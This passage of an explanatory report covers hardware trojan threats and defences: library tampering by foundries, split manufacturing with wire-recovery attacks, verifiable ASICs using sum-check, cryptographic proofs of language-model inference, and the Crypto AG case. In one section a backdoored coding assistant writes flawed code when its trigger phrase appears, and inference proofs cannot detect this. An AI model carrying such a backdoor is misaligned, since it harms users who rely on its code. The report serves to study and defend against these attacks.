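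With a new detector, the machine scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, down from about 240 hours for the same region. The scan showed wiring 160 nanometres wide at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that less than two hours of data would have given comparable images.

That is a large improvement, but the machine is still far too slow to inspect whole chips. The scanned circuit was 3.3 micrometres thick, so one square millimetre of it would take about three years at ten hours per scan, or seven to eight months at two hours. The Bochum team photographed about that area of a chip with much smaller features in 36 hours, although the X-ray scan covered six layers and the photographs only one. The NIST team also had to grind the chip down to those six layers and a few micrometres of silicon before scanning it, so this method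 destroys the chip too.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the chip industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometres. For now, a buyer who wants to see individual cells has to destroy the chip.

### Where the clean layout comes from

Both studies of the four chips assume that the layout was clean when it left the designer. In this experiment, the software used the layout only to identify which type of cell belonged in each position, and it learned from the chip itself what each type looks like. If a foundry altered every copy of one type in the same way, the copies would all match and neither method would flag them.

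Dorschel and colleagues suggest that a designer who has the detailed drawings of the cell library can compare the chip with those instead. But the library usually comes from the foundry. In *LIB-TRAP*, Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) consider a foundry that tampers with the library before the customer has designed anything.

The foundry starts the attack by adding a hidden second input to a buffer. This turns the buffer into an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1. In the customer's version, the hidden input is permanently connected to 0, so the cell behaves like a normal buffer. The customer builds a design with it and sends the layout back. During manufacture, the foundry replaces one of these cells with an active version, whose hidden input is connected to a nearby wire. Whenever that wire carries a 1, the buffer's output is 1, whatever its normal input.

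The tampering is hard to notice because the foundry also supplies the figures for each cell's size, speed and power. In a 32 nm library, the tampered buffer is 12% larger than the clean one. In one of the simulated designs, a network controller, the tampered library raised switching power by about 8%. A customer would need a clean library to see either difference. Activating a single trojan in an encryption circuit of 14,683 cells changed switching power by less than 0.5%.

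Dharavath and colleagues also trained several machine-learning programs to recognise infected designs and report that the programs did poorly. This was a weak test because the programs were given only totals such as area, power and the number of cells. A design with one or ten active trojans has exactly the same area and number of cells as the dormant version. The training data also covered only three basic circuits.

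The study did not use a microscope. The active cell needs a connection to a neighbouring wire, and the customer's layout does not contain that connection, so a comparison that included the wiring might well expose it, though photographs of the cells alone might not. If the foundry had instead put a complete trojan into the library version of the cell, the chip would match the layout exactly, and the customer would have to find the trojan by studying the cell.

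The same is true of a trojan in a design block bought from another company. The buyer of an off-the-shelf chip has no layout to compare it with, but can still pay for photographs of every layer and reconstruct the circuit from them. An analyst would then have to work out what millions of gates are for and decide which should not be there. Researchers face a similar problem when they try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network are for.

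## Dividing manufacture between two foundries

In split manufacturing, the designer gives an untrusted foundry only part of a chip's layout, and a second, trusted foundry finishes the chip. This is meant to keep the untrusted foundry from working out what the gates are for, even though it can see them.

### How the work is divided

The untrusted foundry, which has the more advanced equipment, makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. It then ships the unfinished wafers to the trusted foundry, which adds the remaining layers. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to DARPA around 2006.

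An older foundry can make the upper wiring layers because their wires are much coarser. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, by Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, reports that in one 45-nanometre process the wires in the three lowest layers repeat every 130 to 140 nanometres, those in the next three every 280, and those in the top two every 1,600.

The two factories' work has to fit together where it meets. Each via from the trusted foundry must land on a wire from the untrusted one, with some metal to spare on both sides. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic rule:

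wire width ≥ via width + 2 × margin

If the via is 100 nanometres wide and the margin is 20 nanometres on each side, the wire must be at least 140 nanometres wide. Newer processes have more complicated rules. They also fill each via and the wire above it with metal in a single step, so the first foundry has to stop after a layer of wires, not a layer of vias.

The untrusted foundry can still tell what type each gate is, but it can't see many of the connections between gates. Suppose an attacker there wants to disable a processor's permission check. The layout contains thousands of similar gates, and the wires that would identify the right one are missing. The attacker can still carry out attacks that don't require finding a particular gate, such as making the whole chip wear out early.

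Dividing the chip at a lower layer hides more wires from the untrusted foundry, but the lowest wires are the hardest to make. Polla (2011), in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a presentation for a US government program, acknowledges that the first layers of wiring need the same manufacturing capability as the transistors. The trusted foundry would then have to be nearly as advanced as the untrusted one, and a buyer with access to such a foundry would hardly need the untrusted one.

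### IARPA's test chips

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched the Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) program in 2011. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013), the government had found that its trusted foundries could not provide everything it needed. Polla told prospective bidders that the agencies wanted the best chips that foreign foundries could make, with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry.

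The plan was to start at 130 nanometres and reach 22 nanometres in four years. Contractors would design, manufacture and test chips twice in each of three phases, while Sandia coordinated the two foundries' work. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* lists seven prime contractors, including Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford and Northrop Grumman.

Polla expected that any malicious circuits would be "either detected or simply not powered", because the trusted foundry would add the later wiring. But if the untrusted foundry also makes the local power lines that feed each row of gates, an added gate can draw power from the same lines as its neighbours.

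Perez and Pagliarini describe several chips built this way. For one group of 130-nanometre test chips, GlobalFoundries in Singapore served as the untrusted foundry and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. One design was a small memory for image processing. Memory's repetitive structure is easy to recognise, so the researchers built it from less regular parts. Ten split-manufactured chips ran at the same clock speed as a conventional version and used 75% of the area and 88% of the power, but these savings came from the new memory design, which the conventional chips did not use. Another design, a digital-to-analogue converter, performed almost identically whether or not its manufacture was split.

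Cornell researchers also had a programmable chip made at 65 nanometres, but tested their methods for disguising the layout only in simulation. Perez and Pagliarini report a performance loss of about 5% and almost no manufacturing faults across the published chips.

These results show that two foundries can make a working chip together, at least in small numbers and with older processes. Demonstrating near-total assurance against tampering would also require someone to try to attack the chips, which these results don't cover. The test chips that Perez and Pagliarini describe were also made with processes much larger than 22 nanometres.

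GlobalFoundries now owns IBM's factories, so both halves of the 130-nanometre chips would come from the same company. This is awkward because split manufacturing protects a design only if the two foundries don't share their files.

### One gate among k

In *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (2013), Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues proposed a precise measure of how much protection a designer gains by hiding some wires. They assumed an unusually well-informed attacker, who works at the untrusted foundry and also has the complete list of gates and connections. The attacker knows which gate to alter but still has to find it on the silicon.

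A chip is k-secure if every gate looks the same as at least k − 1 others in the wiring that the untrusted foundry can see. An attempt to alter one particular gate then succeeds with probability at most 1/k. The attacker could alter all k candidates, but the larger change would be easier to notice.

The designer increases k by moving wires from the visible layers to the hidden ones. If every wire is hidden, the foundry sees only unconnected gates and cannot tell one AND gate from another. Hiding all the wires in one small test circuit gave k = 48, so a single attempt would succeed at most about 2% of the time.

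Perez and Pagliarini report that securing that circuit this way increased its total wire length by 477%, to nearly six times the original. Longer wires slow down signals and use more power. A later method also adds dummy gates and wires to make gates look alike. It reached k = 15 with 18% more area and about three times as much wire, and k = 25 with roughly 60% more area and four times as much wire. A phone maker would not accept such increases, although a weapons program might for a few critical circuits.

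The 1/k limit also covers only one attempt on one chip. If a mask carries ten copies of the chip, the foundry could alter a different gate in each. With k = 48, the chance that one of them contains a working trojan rises to about 21%. The other nine copies would contain a misplaced trojan, which might cause faults that reveal the attack.

The limit also assumes that an attacker can learn nothing from the gates' positions. Perez and Pagliarini point out that Imeson and colleagues did not test their circuits against an attacker who uses position as a clue.

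### Guessing the missing wires

The positions of components on a chip are a very good clue to how they are connected. In 2013, Rajendran and colleagues published an attack that uses this clue to infer the missing connections from only the part of the layout that the untrusted foundry receives.

They began by counting the ways to wire the chip. If any of N loose outputs could connect to any of N loose inputs, there would be 2 to the power N² ways, or about 10³⁰ for N = 10. But designers usually bring a signal into a block of circuitry only once and branch it inside, so each loose output connects to exactly one loose input. That leaves N! possible pairings, or 3,628,800 for ten wires. A computer could list them all in seconds, but for 100 wires the number is about 10¹⁵⁸.

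The attacker doesn't have to try them all, because design software places connected parts close together to keep wires short. The attack works as follows:

1. Reconstruct the gates and visible connections from the layout.
2. Pick a loose input, and list the loose outputs that could feed it. Leave out any that would create a loop, since ordinary logic rarely contains one.
3. Connect the input to the nearest output on the list.
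4. Repeat until no loose ends remain.

On nine small test circuits, this recovered 96% of the missing connections on average. It recovered every missing connection in the smallest circuit, which has only a handful of gates.

The high figure depends partly on how Rajendran and colleagues prepared the circuits. They divided each one into two blocks, which made the loose ends few and easy to match. Many modern designs have no such blocks. Perez and Pagliarini collected results from later attacks on undivided and much larger circuits:

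| Attack | Gates in circuit | Missing connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest pin, circuit in two blocks (2013) | 3,513 | 94% |
| Nearest pin, undivided circuit (2018) | 3,513 | 42% |
| Network flow, undivided circuit (2018) | 3,513 | 93% |
| Nearest pin, undivided circuit (2018) | 94,249 | Less than 1% |
| Network flow, undivided circuit (2018) | 94,249 | 17% |
| Position of gates (2016) | 847,000 | 5.5% |
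| Machine learning (2018) | 847,000 | 2–3% |

The network-flow attack chooses all the connections together to minimize their total penalty. Besides distance and loops, it uses three clues: a gate can drive only a limited load, a wire that breaks off usually points towards its destination, and no connection may make the circuit too slow for its clock.

The machine-learning attack trains a program on pairs of loose ends from complete layouts, then uses it to predict which pairs in a new layout belong together. Its score is not directly comparable with the one above it in the table because the researchers divided the chip at a higher layer. The attacker needs complete layouts for training, but a foundry that makes other customers' chips would probably have them.

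Low percentages for large circuits are weaker evidence of security than they seem. Random pairing gets one connection right on average, regardless of the number of connections, so getting even 2% of many thousands right is far better than chance. The machine-learning attack also produced shortlists that contained the right partner about 83% of the time. An attacker could study these by hand for the few wires that matter.

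How many hidden wires an attacker must identify depends on the aim. Copying a design requires nearly all of them, and with 100 hidden wires and a 96% success rate on each, the chance of getting every one right is under 2%. A trojan might depend on only three. The attacker would identify all three about 88% of the time with a 96% success rate per wire, but only about once in 200 attempts with a 17% rate. These figures treat each guess as independent, and a real attacker would look for a target where the clues are unusually clear.

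Another attack, from 2019, doesn't depend on position. The attacker buys a finished chip, treats each missing connection as a switch with an unknown setting, and has a program search for settings that reproduce the chip's outputs. This recovered a working equivalent of every circuit the researchers tried, including one with 94,249 gates. Military chips are rarely on sale, but a foundry that obtained one from an early batch could use it to plan an attack on a later batch.

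### Defences and their overheads

Rajendran and colleagues proposed swapping the positions of some loose ends so that the nearest partner is often the wrong one. Their attack still recovered 87% of the connections. They argued that the recovery rate was the wrong measure of a defence, because the few mistakes changed 42% of the output bits on average, close to the 50% that would make a copied design useless. Swapping therefore works well against theft but less well against trojans, because the attacker still locates 87% of the wires correctly.

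Later defences disrupt the clues more thoroughly. In *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues respond to the network-flow attack, which they say had left most earlier schemes highly vulnerable. They group gates that do not connect to each other and place each group together, so closeness no longer suggests a connection. On the circuit with 3,513 gates, this cut the recovery rate from 13% to 2%.

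Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, go further and deliberately lay out the wrong circuit. They swap connections at random before the design software places the gates, so the software optimises the wrong design, and the trusted foundry's wiring then restores the right one. The nearest-pin attack recovered none of the swapped connections in the same circuit. Perez and Pagliarini put the overhead in power, speed and area below 10%.

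Results on larger circuits are less consistent. One defence, which moves gates around, was tested in three versions on the 94,249-gate circuit. The recovery rate was 15% without the defence and between 14% and 17% with it, and two of the versions helped the attacker slightly. Another defence, which reroutes wires, reduced the rate on that circuit from about 12% to under 3% and used less than 5% more wire.

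All these defences are vulnerable to attackers who change their methods. In Knechtel and colleagues' contest, such attackers undid much of the best team's work. A layout that defeats the nearest-pin attack may still contain clues that another program can use. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* tries to avoid this by building a secret key into the circuit and routing it through the trusted foundry's wiring. The protection is meant to hold as long as the key stays secret, even if the attacker knows the method. The paper defines security formally and gives proofs.

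Designers also have to decide how many wires to hide. *Revisiting Obfuscation Metrics for Trusted Fabrication of Designs* (Nigussie, 2023), a study for the US Army's research laboratory, examines eight designs of up to 1.5 million cells. It calls the overhead of cutting every connection "untenable" and suggests starting by cutting about 41% of the connections along a typical path through the logic. At that point, roughly half of the comparison points in the partial circuit no longer match the original. This mismatch measures how incomplete the foundry's part is, but not how well an attacker could guess the rest.

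### Why it stayed in the laboratory

Foundries have little reason to cooperate. One has to release unfinished wafers, and the other has to accept wafers it did not make and adapt its process to them. Perez and Pagliarini think that finding two willing foundries "could be next to impossible", and that this is why few of the published methods have been tried on real chips. IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries once shared a manufacturing platform that might have helped, but it no longer exists.

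Nobody has published yields from mass production either. Rajendran and colleagues warn that thin wafers may crack or their layers may separate in transit, and that the parts need extra area for alignment. When finished chips fail, the two foundries may also disagree about which was at fault.

Ready-made design blocks are another obstacle. A memory block typically uses four or five layers of wiring, so dividing manufacture below that level splits the block between the foundries. The vendor would have to redesign the block for two processes, and some vendors don't show customers the full layout.

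Armed forces were the most likely customers for split manufacturing, but it did not end their need for trusted foundries. In *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, a US trade body, reviewed the method and three alternatives. The group concluded that a chip whose logic must stay confidential still had to come from an accredited foundry. It suggested moving the confidential part of such a design onto a separate chip, so that only that chip would need the trusted foundry.

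The military still has a reason to use split manufacturing. Nigussie wrote in 2023 that advanced foundries offered chips that were a tenth of the size of those from trusted suppliers and five times as energy efficient. But the method remains mostly a subject of research. *TetrisLock* (2025), which applies the same idea to preparing programs for quantum computers, cites research articles as evidence that split manufacturing works on chips.

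### Chiplets on a trusted base

The work is easier to divide with chiplets, which can sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wires between them. Untrusted foundries can make the chiplets with advanced processes, while a trusted one makes the interposer. Each foundry delivers a finished part, so nobody has to ship half-made wafers or match the finest wires of two processes.

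*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reviews two versions of this approach. A passive interposer contains only wires. It hides how the chiplets connect, which makes it harder for a foundry to work out what each chiplet is for and where a trojan would do the most damage. An active interposer also contains logic. A 65- or 90-nanometre process is good enough to make one, so a trusted domestic foundry could realistically do it.

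The active version can also restrict what the chiplets do while they run. Every request to read or write shared memory must pass through the interposer, which blocks any request that isn't on that chiplet's list of permitted operations. A second set of checkers monitors the messages that keep the processors' local copies of memory consistent, because a trojan could forge these messages to overwrite data it isn't permitted to change. On a design with 64 processor cores, these checkers slowed standard test programs by about 4% on average.

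Williams and colleagues, who are mostly reviewing their own earlier designs, say the approach can stop the full range of threats they identify, but those threats concern communication between chiplets. The interposer would not stop an encryption chiplet that secretly used predictable keys, because the chiplet would send only permitted messages. Detecting the predictable keys requires checking the chiplet's output.

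The threat is also partly in the future. Williams and colleagues report that in nearly all current systems one company designs all the chiplets and another manufactures them. They expect buyers to start mixing chiplets from many vendors soon.

Split manufacturing works only if the buyer has the complete design and can keep part of it from the untrusted maker. A buyer who uses ready-made chiplets can withhold only the connections between them. With an off-the-shelf chip or a downloaded neural network, the maker already has everything, so the buyer has nothing to withhold.

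## Checking an untrusted chip's answers with a trusted one

A buyer who cannot hide a design from its maker can still check what the finished chip computes. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed pairing two chips. The prover, a fast chip from an untrusted foundry, computes each answer and a proof that the answer is right. The checker, a slow chip from a trusted foundry, tests the proof and rejects the answer if the proof fails.

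If the fast chip gives a wrong answer, the checker almost certainly rejects it, even if the trojan's trigger has never occurred before. This holds whether the foundry added a capacitor, swapped a cell or changed the doping of a few transistors, so nobody needs to know whether the chip contains a trojan. The checker could even be software on an old processor made before anyone worried about trojans.

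The proof shows only that the answers are correct. A prover with a trojan could still stop working, or give correct answers while sending secrets out by radio. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that someone trusted connects the prover to the checker and isolates the prover from everything else, and they treat hidden leaks as a separate problem.

### The sum-check protocol

The method depends on sum-check, a protocol from 1992 for checking a long sum without adding it up. Suppose both chips know the formula g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y and work modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The prover claims that the four values of g, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 11.

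1. The prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1), leaving X unknown, and sends the result, 5X + 3.
2. The checker tries X = 0 and X = 1. It gets 3 and 8, which add up to 11 as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random value for X, say 4, and gets 5 × 4 + 3 = 23. The prover must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23.
4. The prover sends g(4, Y), which is 7Y + 8. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23.
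5. The checker picks a random value for Y, say 10, and gets 78. It then works out g(4, 10) = 8 + 40 + 30 = 78 for itself and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. It can't send 5X + 3, whose values add up to 11, so it has to send a different line, such as 6X + 3. Two different lines cross at most once, and these cross at X = 0. Unless the checker happens to pick 0, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. If the checker picks X = 4, for example, the prover has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) is 27 when the true total is 23. It can escape detection in that round only if the checker picks one particular value of Y.

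Each round gives the prover at most one chance in 97, so a false sum passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) gives the general bound as the sum of the polynomials' degrees across all rounds, divided by the number of possible random values. The prover must send each formula before it learns the next random number, because if it knew the numbers in advance, it could choose false lines that cross the true ones at those numbers.

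Adding four numbers directly would have been easier. But a sum over 30 such variables has more than a billion terms, and sum-check still takes only 30 rounds.

To apply this to a circuit, the designer writes the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The output of each gate is then a sum over all pairs of gates in the layer before:

V(g) = Σ [add(g, a, b) × (V(a) + V(b)) + mult(g, a, b) × V(a) × V(b)]

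Here V is a gate's output. The factor add(g, a, b) is 1 if gate g adds the outputs of a and b, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Sum-check reduces a claim about the final outputs to a claim about the previous layer. Repeating this layer by layer reduces it to a claim about the inputs, which the checker already has.

Real systems use far more than 97 values. For their general measurements, Wahby and colleagues worked modulo 2⁶¹ − 1. If a circuit has 20 layers of 16,384 gates and as many outputs as a layer has gates, their formula for the chance of accepting a wrong answer gives

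(14 + 5 × 20 × 14) ÷ 2⁶¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁶

where 14 is the base-2 logarithm of 16,384. The limit holds however much computing power the prover has.

### When two chips beat one

Pairing an untrusted prover with a trusted checker is worthwhile only if the two together use fewer resources than doing the whole computation on the trusted chip. Wahby and colleagues designed hardware for both, in a system called Zebra. They did not manufacture it, but estimated its resource use from simulated circuits, published measurements and a model of how resource use changes between manufacturing processes.

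Proving is a lot of work. For the 20-layer circuit, with equal numbers of additions and multiplications, their simplified cost model gives these totals:

| Task | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Running the circuit directly | About 164,000 |
| Checking a proof | About 100,000 |
| Producing a proof | About 73 million |

The prover does about 450 times as many multiplications as running the computation directly, so each one must use very little energy. In the main comparison, the trusted chip uses a 350-nanometre process and the untrusted one a 7-nanometre process. Energy per operation falls roughly with the cube of feature size, so each of the prover's operations uses about 1/125,000 as much energy as one on the trusted chip. As a result, the checker uses almost all the energy.

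The checker saves only about two-fifths of the multiplications in this example because it still has to process every input and output. It saves more on circuits with more layers.

Wahby and colleagues estimated the resources needed for two real tasks. One was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that some signal processing and encryption programs use. Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip on transforms of 1,024 points and was two to three times better on larger ones. With 8,192 points, the checker used about 17,000 microjoules for its calculations and the prover about 150. The other task was a step in agreeing on encryption keys. Zebra was about twice as good as the trusted chip when running several hundred of these steps in parallel, but all of them had to use the same secret number.

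A computation can be checked this way only if it has tens of thousands of operations, many of them in parallel, and consists naturally of additions and multiplications. Comparing numbers, manipulating individual bits and looking things up in memory all make the circuit much larger. These requirements exclude most ordinary software, including the permission checks and login programs that earlier trojans attacked.

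The trusted process must also be more than a decade behind the untrusted one. That could suit a country like India, whose 800-nanometre technology Wahby and colleagues describe as 25 years old, but it suits the Pentagon poorly because GlobalFoundries' accredited process is nominally 12 nanometres. By the cube rule, a 3-nanometre process would use 1/64 of the energy per operation. A prover doing 450 times the work would then use about seven times the energy the trusted chip would need to run the circuit itself. By this rough estimate, the gap between the two processes is probably still too small.

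Zebra is also awkward to operate. The checker's random numbers require preparatory calculations, which take roughly 12 to 15 operations per gate, more work than the original computation. A trusted party must do these in advance and deliver the results on an encrypted hard drive. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. Thousands of checkers can share one set of calculations. But if any checker rejects an answer, the operators must stop using the numbers that checker has seen, because a malicious prover could time its failures to signal those numbers to other provers.

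### Chips from different makers

A cheaper approach is to have two foundries make the chip, then run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, a trusted processor can raise an alarm or switch the system to a safe state. This approach roughly doubles the hardware but works for any computation with a repeatable result, including those Zebra can't handle.

Comparing chips from two foundries provides no assurance if the foundries collude. Wahby and colleagues considered this a real possibility because there were so few advanced foundries. They counted 13 in five countries and had heard that only four would be able to manufacture at 14 nanometres or below. Comparison also fails without collusion if the trojan is already in the design, as in the processor that King and colleagues altered, because both foundries' chips would then contain it.

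Buyers of off-the-shelf processors can check chips with different designs against each other. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) describes an earlier method, SAFER PATH, that runs one program on processors from several vendors. This protects against a trojan in one vendor's design, but it may fail if two vendors bought the same infected block from a third company.

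*Software Variants* proposes running two differently written versions of the same program on a single processor, in the hope that a trojan that corrupts one will not corrupt the other in the same way. A third, more different version is kept in reserve for rare cases. The buyer no longer needs several vendors, but the method covers only trojans that corrupt a program's results. It also depends on the versions differing in a way that affects whether an unknown trigger activates the trojan.

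Another option is to repeat some of the untrusted chip's work later on a trusted processor. This works well if the chip is often wrong, but rechecking a random 1% of answers has a 99% chance of missing a trojan that corrupts a single answer at a critical moment.

### Proofs of neural network inference

Inference, which means running a trained network on an input, consists mostly of layers of multiplications and additions, so it suits sum-check well. *SafetyNets* (2017) used the protocol to check networks running on an untrusted cloud service, but it could handle only networks made entirely of these operations. Most networks also contain other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which requires a comparison.

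Later systems can prove these steps too, and they work on language models. They are mainly meant for hosted models, where a customer who pays for a large model can't otherwise tell if the company answers with a smaller, cheaper one. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can prove which model ran without revealing its weights. The system took about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor to prove a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights.

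By November 2026, such proofs were feasible for much larger models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic built with outside researchers. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a kind of fingerprint of its weights, then proves that each response came from that model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system for models whose weights are public. The figures below come from *Sable* and from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Tokens are words or pieces of words.

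| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32.5 billion weights |
| Time to prove, on one graphics processor | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one sequence of 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to inference | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
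| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable's overhead looks lower partly because Solberg measured it against Sable's own software for running the model. Against a faster standard program, the overhead is a factor of about 90. The 4,096-token proof still costs only 6.4 cents. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-weight model. Some of that gain comes from using a faster processor and not hiding the weights.

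By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token after the text, according to Solberg, although an option checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random word choices. However, a company with secret weights couldn't use Sable safely, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation needed for a full proof by checking only a sample of the calculation. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals randomly chosen paths through it. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included a 7-billion-weight language model. The method should catch a provider that substitutes another model, since nearly every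 step would change, but the sample could miss a small change.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that these proofs could show auditors whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated. They could also expose an employee or intruder who tampers with a model after release. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them on a trusted machine gains little from these proofs, because they already know which model is running.

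### Why the check needs an exact answer

A valid proof of inference shows that a stated model ran correctly, but not that the model is harmless. The checker can test an answer only against an exact definition of the correct answer, and here that definition comes from the untrusted publisher's weights.

If a coding assistant has a backdoor and someone uses the trigger phrase, it writes a flawed program, and the proof that its weights produced that program is valid. If the company running the model removed the flaw before sending the reply, the check would fail because the reply would no longer match what the weights computed.

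The buyer of a custom chip is better off than the buyer of a model because the chip's buyer, not the foundry, wrote the circuit that the checker uses as its standard. If that circuit already contained a trojan, Zebra would treat the trojan's behaviour as correct. The buyer of a model needs other evidence to judge whether the weights are sound, such as information about how the publisher trained them.

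Even defining the model's arithmetic takes work. Computers normally run language models with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations and on how many requests the machine handles at once. Two machines that nobody has tampered with can therefore get slightly different numbers from the same weights. If one difference changes a single token, the rest of the reply may change too. This also makes it hard to check a model by running it on two companies' hardware and comparing the text.

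Solberg solved this by replacing the rounded arithmetic with whole numbers and fixing every rounding step, which produces a slightly different model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, its most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. FlashProve makes a similar replacement, and its model's next token differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. The proof covers the whole-number version, so an auditor who evaluated the original model would need to evaluate that version as well.

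Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless reply. A request for a login page has many acceptable answers, and a program with a hidden flaw can look like one of them. Comparing answers from different publishers' models doesn't solve this, since even honest models routinely answer the same question differently.

Some tasks have exact conditions for success. If an untrusted model sorts a list, a short trusted program can confirm that the items are in order and that none are missing or added. If the model writes a mathematical proof in the language Lean, software checks every step, so the buyer can accept the proof without trusting the model.

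Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol rejects false claims. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the program that runs all describe the same system, and a person has to read the Lean statements to find out.

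## Alleged and confirmed backdoors in delivered hardware

Nobody has publicly confirmed a foundry-inserted trojan outside the laboratory. The public record includes a cipher company that intelligence agencies secretly owned, a military chip with a hidden means of access, and several accusations with little evidence.

In the table, a claim counts as confirmed if the maker, an official inquiry or internal documents establish it, disputed if informed people contradict each other about it, and unsupported if nobody has published evidence for it.

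| Claim | Stage of tampering | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies weakened Crypto AG's cipher machines | Design | Confirmed |
| The ProASIC3 chip has an undocumented way to read protected data | Design | Confirmed |
| Its maker intended this as a backdoor | Design | Disputed |
| A Chinese factory added it | Manufacture | Unsupported |
| A kill switch in a chip blinded Syria's radar in 2007 | Design or manufacture | Unsupported |
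| Chinese operatives added spy chips to Supermicro's circuit boards | Board assembly | Disputed |
| The NSA altered Cisco routers on their way to Syria | Delivery | Confirmed |
| Nvidia's H20 chips contain backdoors | Design | Unsupported |

### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish cryptographer, sold 140,000 cipher machines to the US Army during the Second World War and founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. Governments bought its machines to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a company prospectus that claims customers in 130 countries.

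Hagelin first cooperated with US intelligence under an informal "gentleman's agreement", which Crypto Museum thinks probably grew out of their wartime dealings. In 1970, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich and ran the company jointly. The Germans called the operation Rubicon and the Americans called it Minerva.

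The agencies now controlled the machines' design and could sell ones whose messages they knew how to read. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* reports that more than 60 countries were customers, including Argentina, Egypt, India, Iran and Libya, while Kornbluh (2020) puts the number above 100. The targets also included allies such as Italy and Greece.

A cipher machine of this kind generates a stream of random-looking symbols from a secret key and mixes it with the message. The recipient's machine generates the same stream from the same key and removes it. The agencies weakened the method that generated the stream, so an eavesdropper who knew the flaw could recover messages without trying every possible key.

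Buyers had the machines in their own offices and could open, test and run them for years, but a weakened machine still encrypted and decrypted every message correctly. Comparing two machines would not have exposed the flaw, because they had to generate identical streams to communicate and so both had it. Checking the circuits against the design would not have helped either, because the flaw was in the design. A buyer needed skilled codebreakers to study the encryption method itself, and a government with enough of them could probably have built its own machines.

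Crypto Museum reports that several employees who were not in on the secret, and even some customers, discovered weaknesses during the 1970s. The company usually told them that the method was old and that an improved version would come out soon. This excuse was plausible because ciphers do become obsolete, and it kept customers waiting for another machine from the same owners.

Suspicion of Crypto AG grew after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of its salesmen, in 1992 and held him for about nine months as a suspected spy. He apparently knew nothing of the arrangement. In the 1990s, European newspapers reported on the company's links to intelligence agencies, mostly in German, but the reports were not conclusive. Crypto AG stayed in business. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

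At least one other government knew about Crypto AG. An inquiry by the Swiss Parliament (2020) found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information from the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The service kept quiet and benefited from the weakness. Swissinfo gives the example of a hostage affair in Libya. In the summer of 2019 the head of the service's successor agency ordered a review, before learning that journalists were investigating. The inquiry criticised the agency for then playing down the case instead of clarifying its legal position.

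In February 2020, after more than two years of work, journalists from the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television published proof of the operation, based on internal CIA and BND documents. Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, confirmed it in full. The countries that had bought the machines said very little, and Swissinfo suggests that commenting would have meant admitting negligence.

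Technical examination gave some buyers reason to worry, but only documents established who had weakened the machines and why. Vetting the manufacturer as the Pentagon vets foundries might not have helped a foreign buyer either, because an inspector would have found a reputable Swiss company with qualified engineers, most of whom did not know who owned it.

### The ProASIC3 test port

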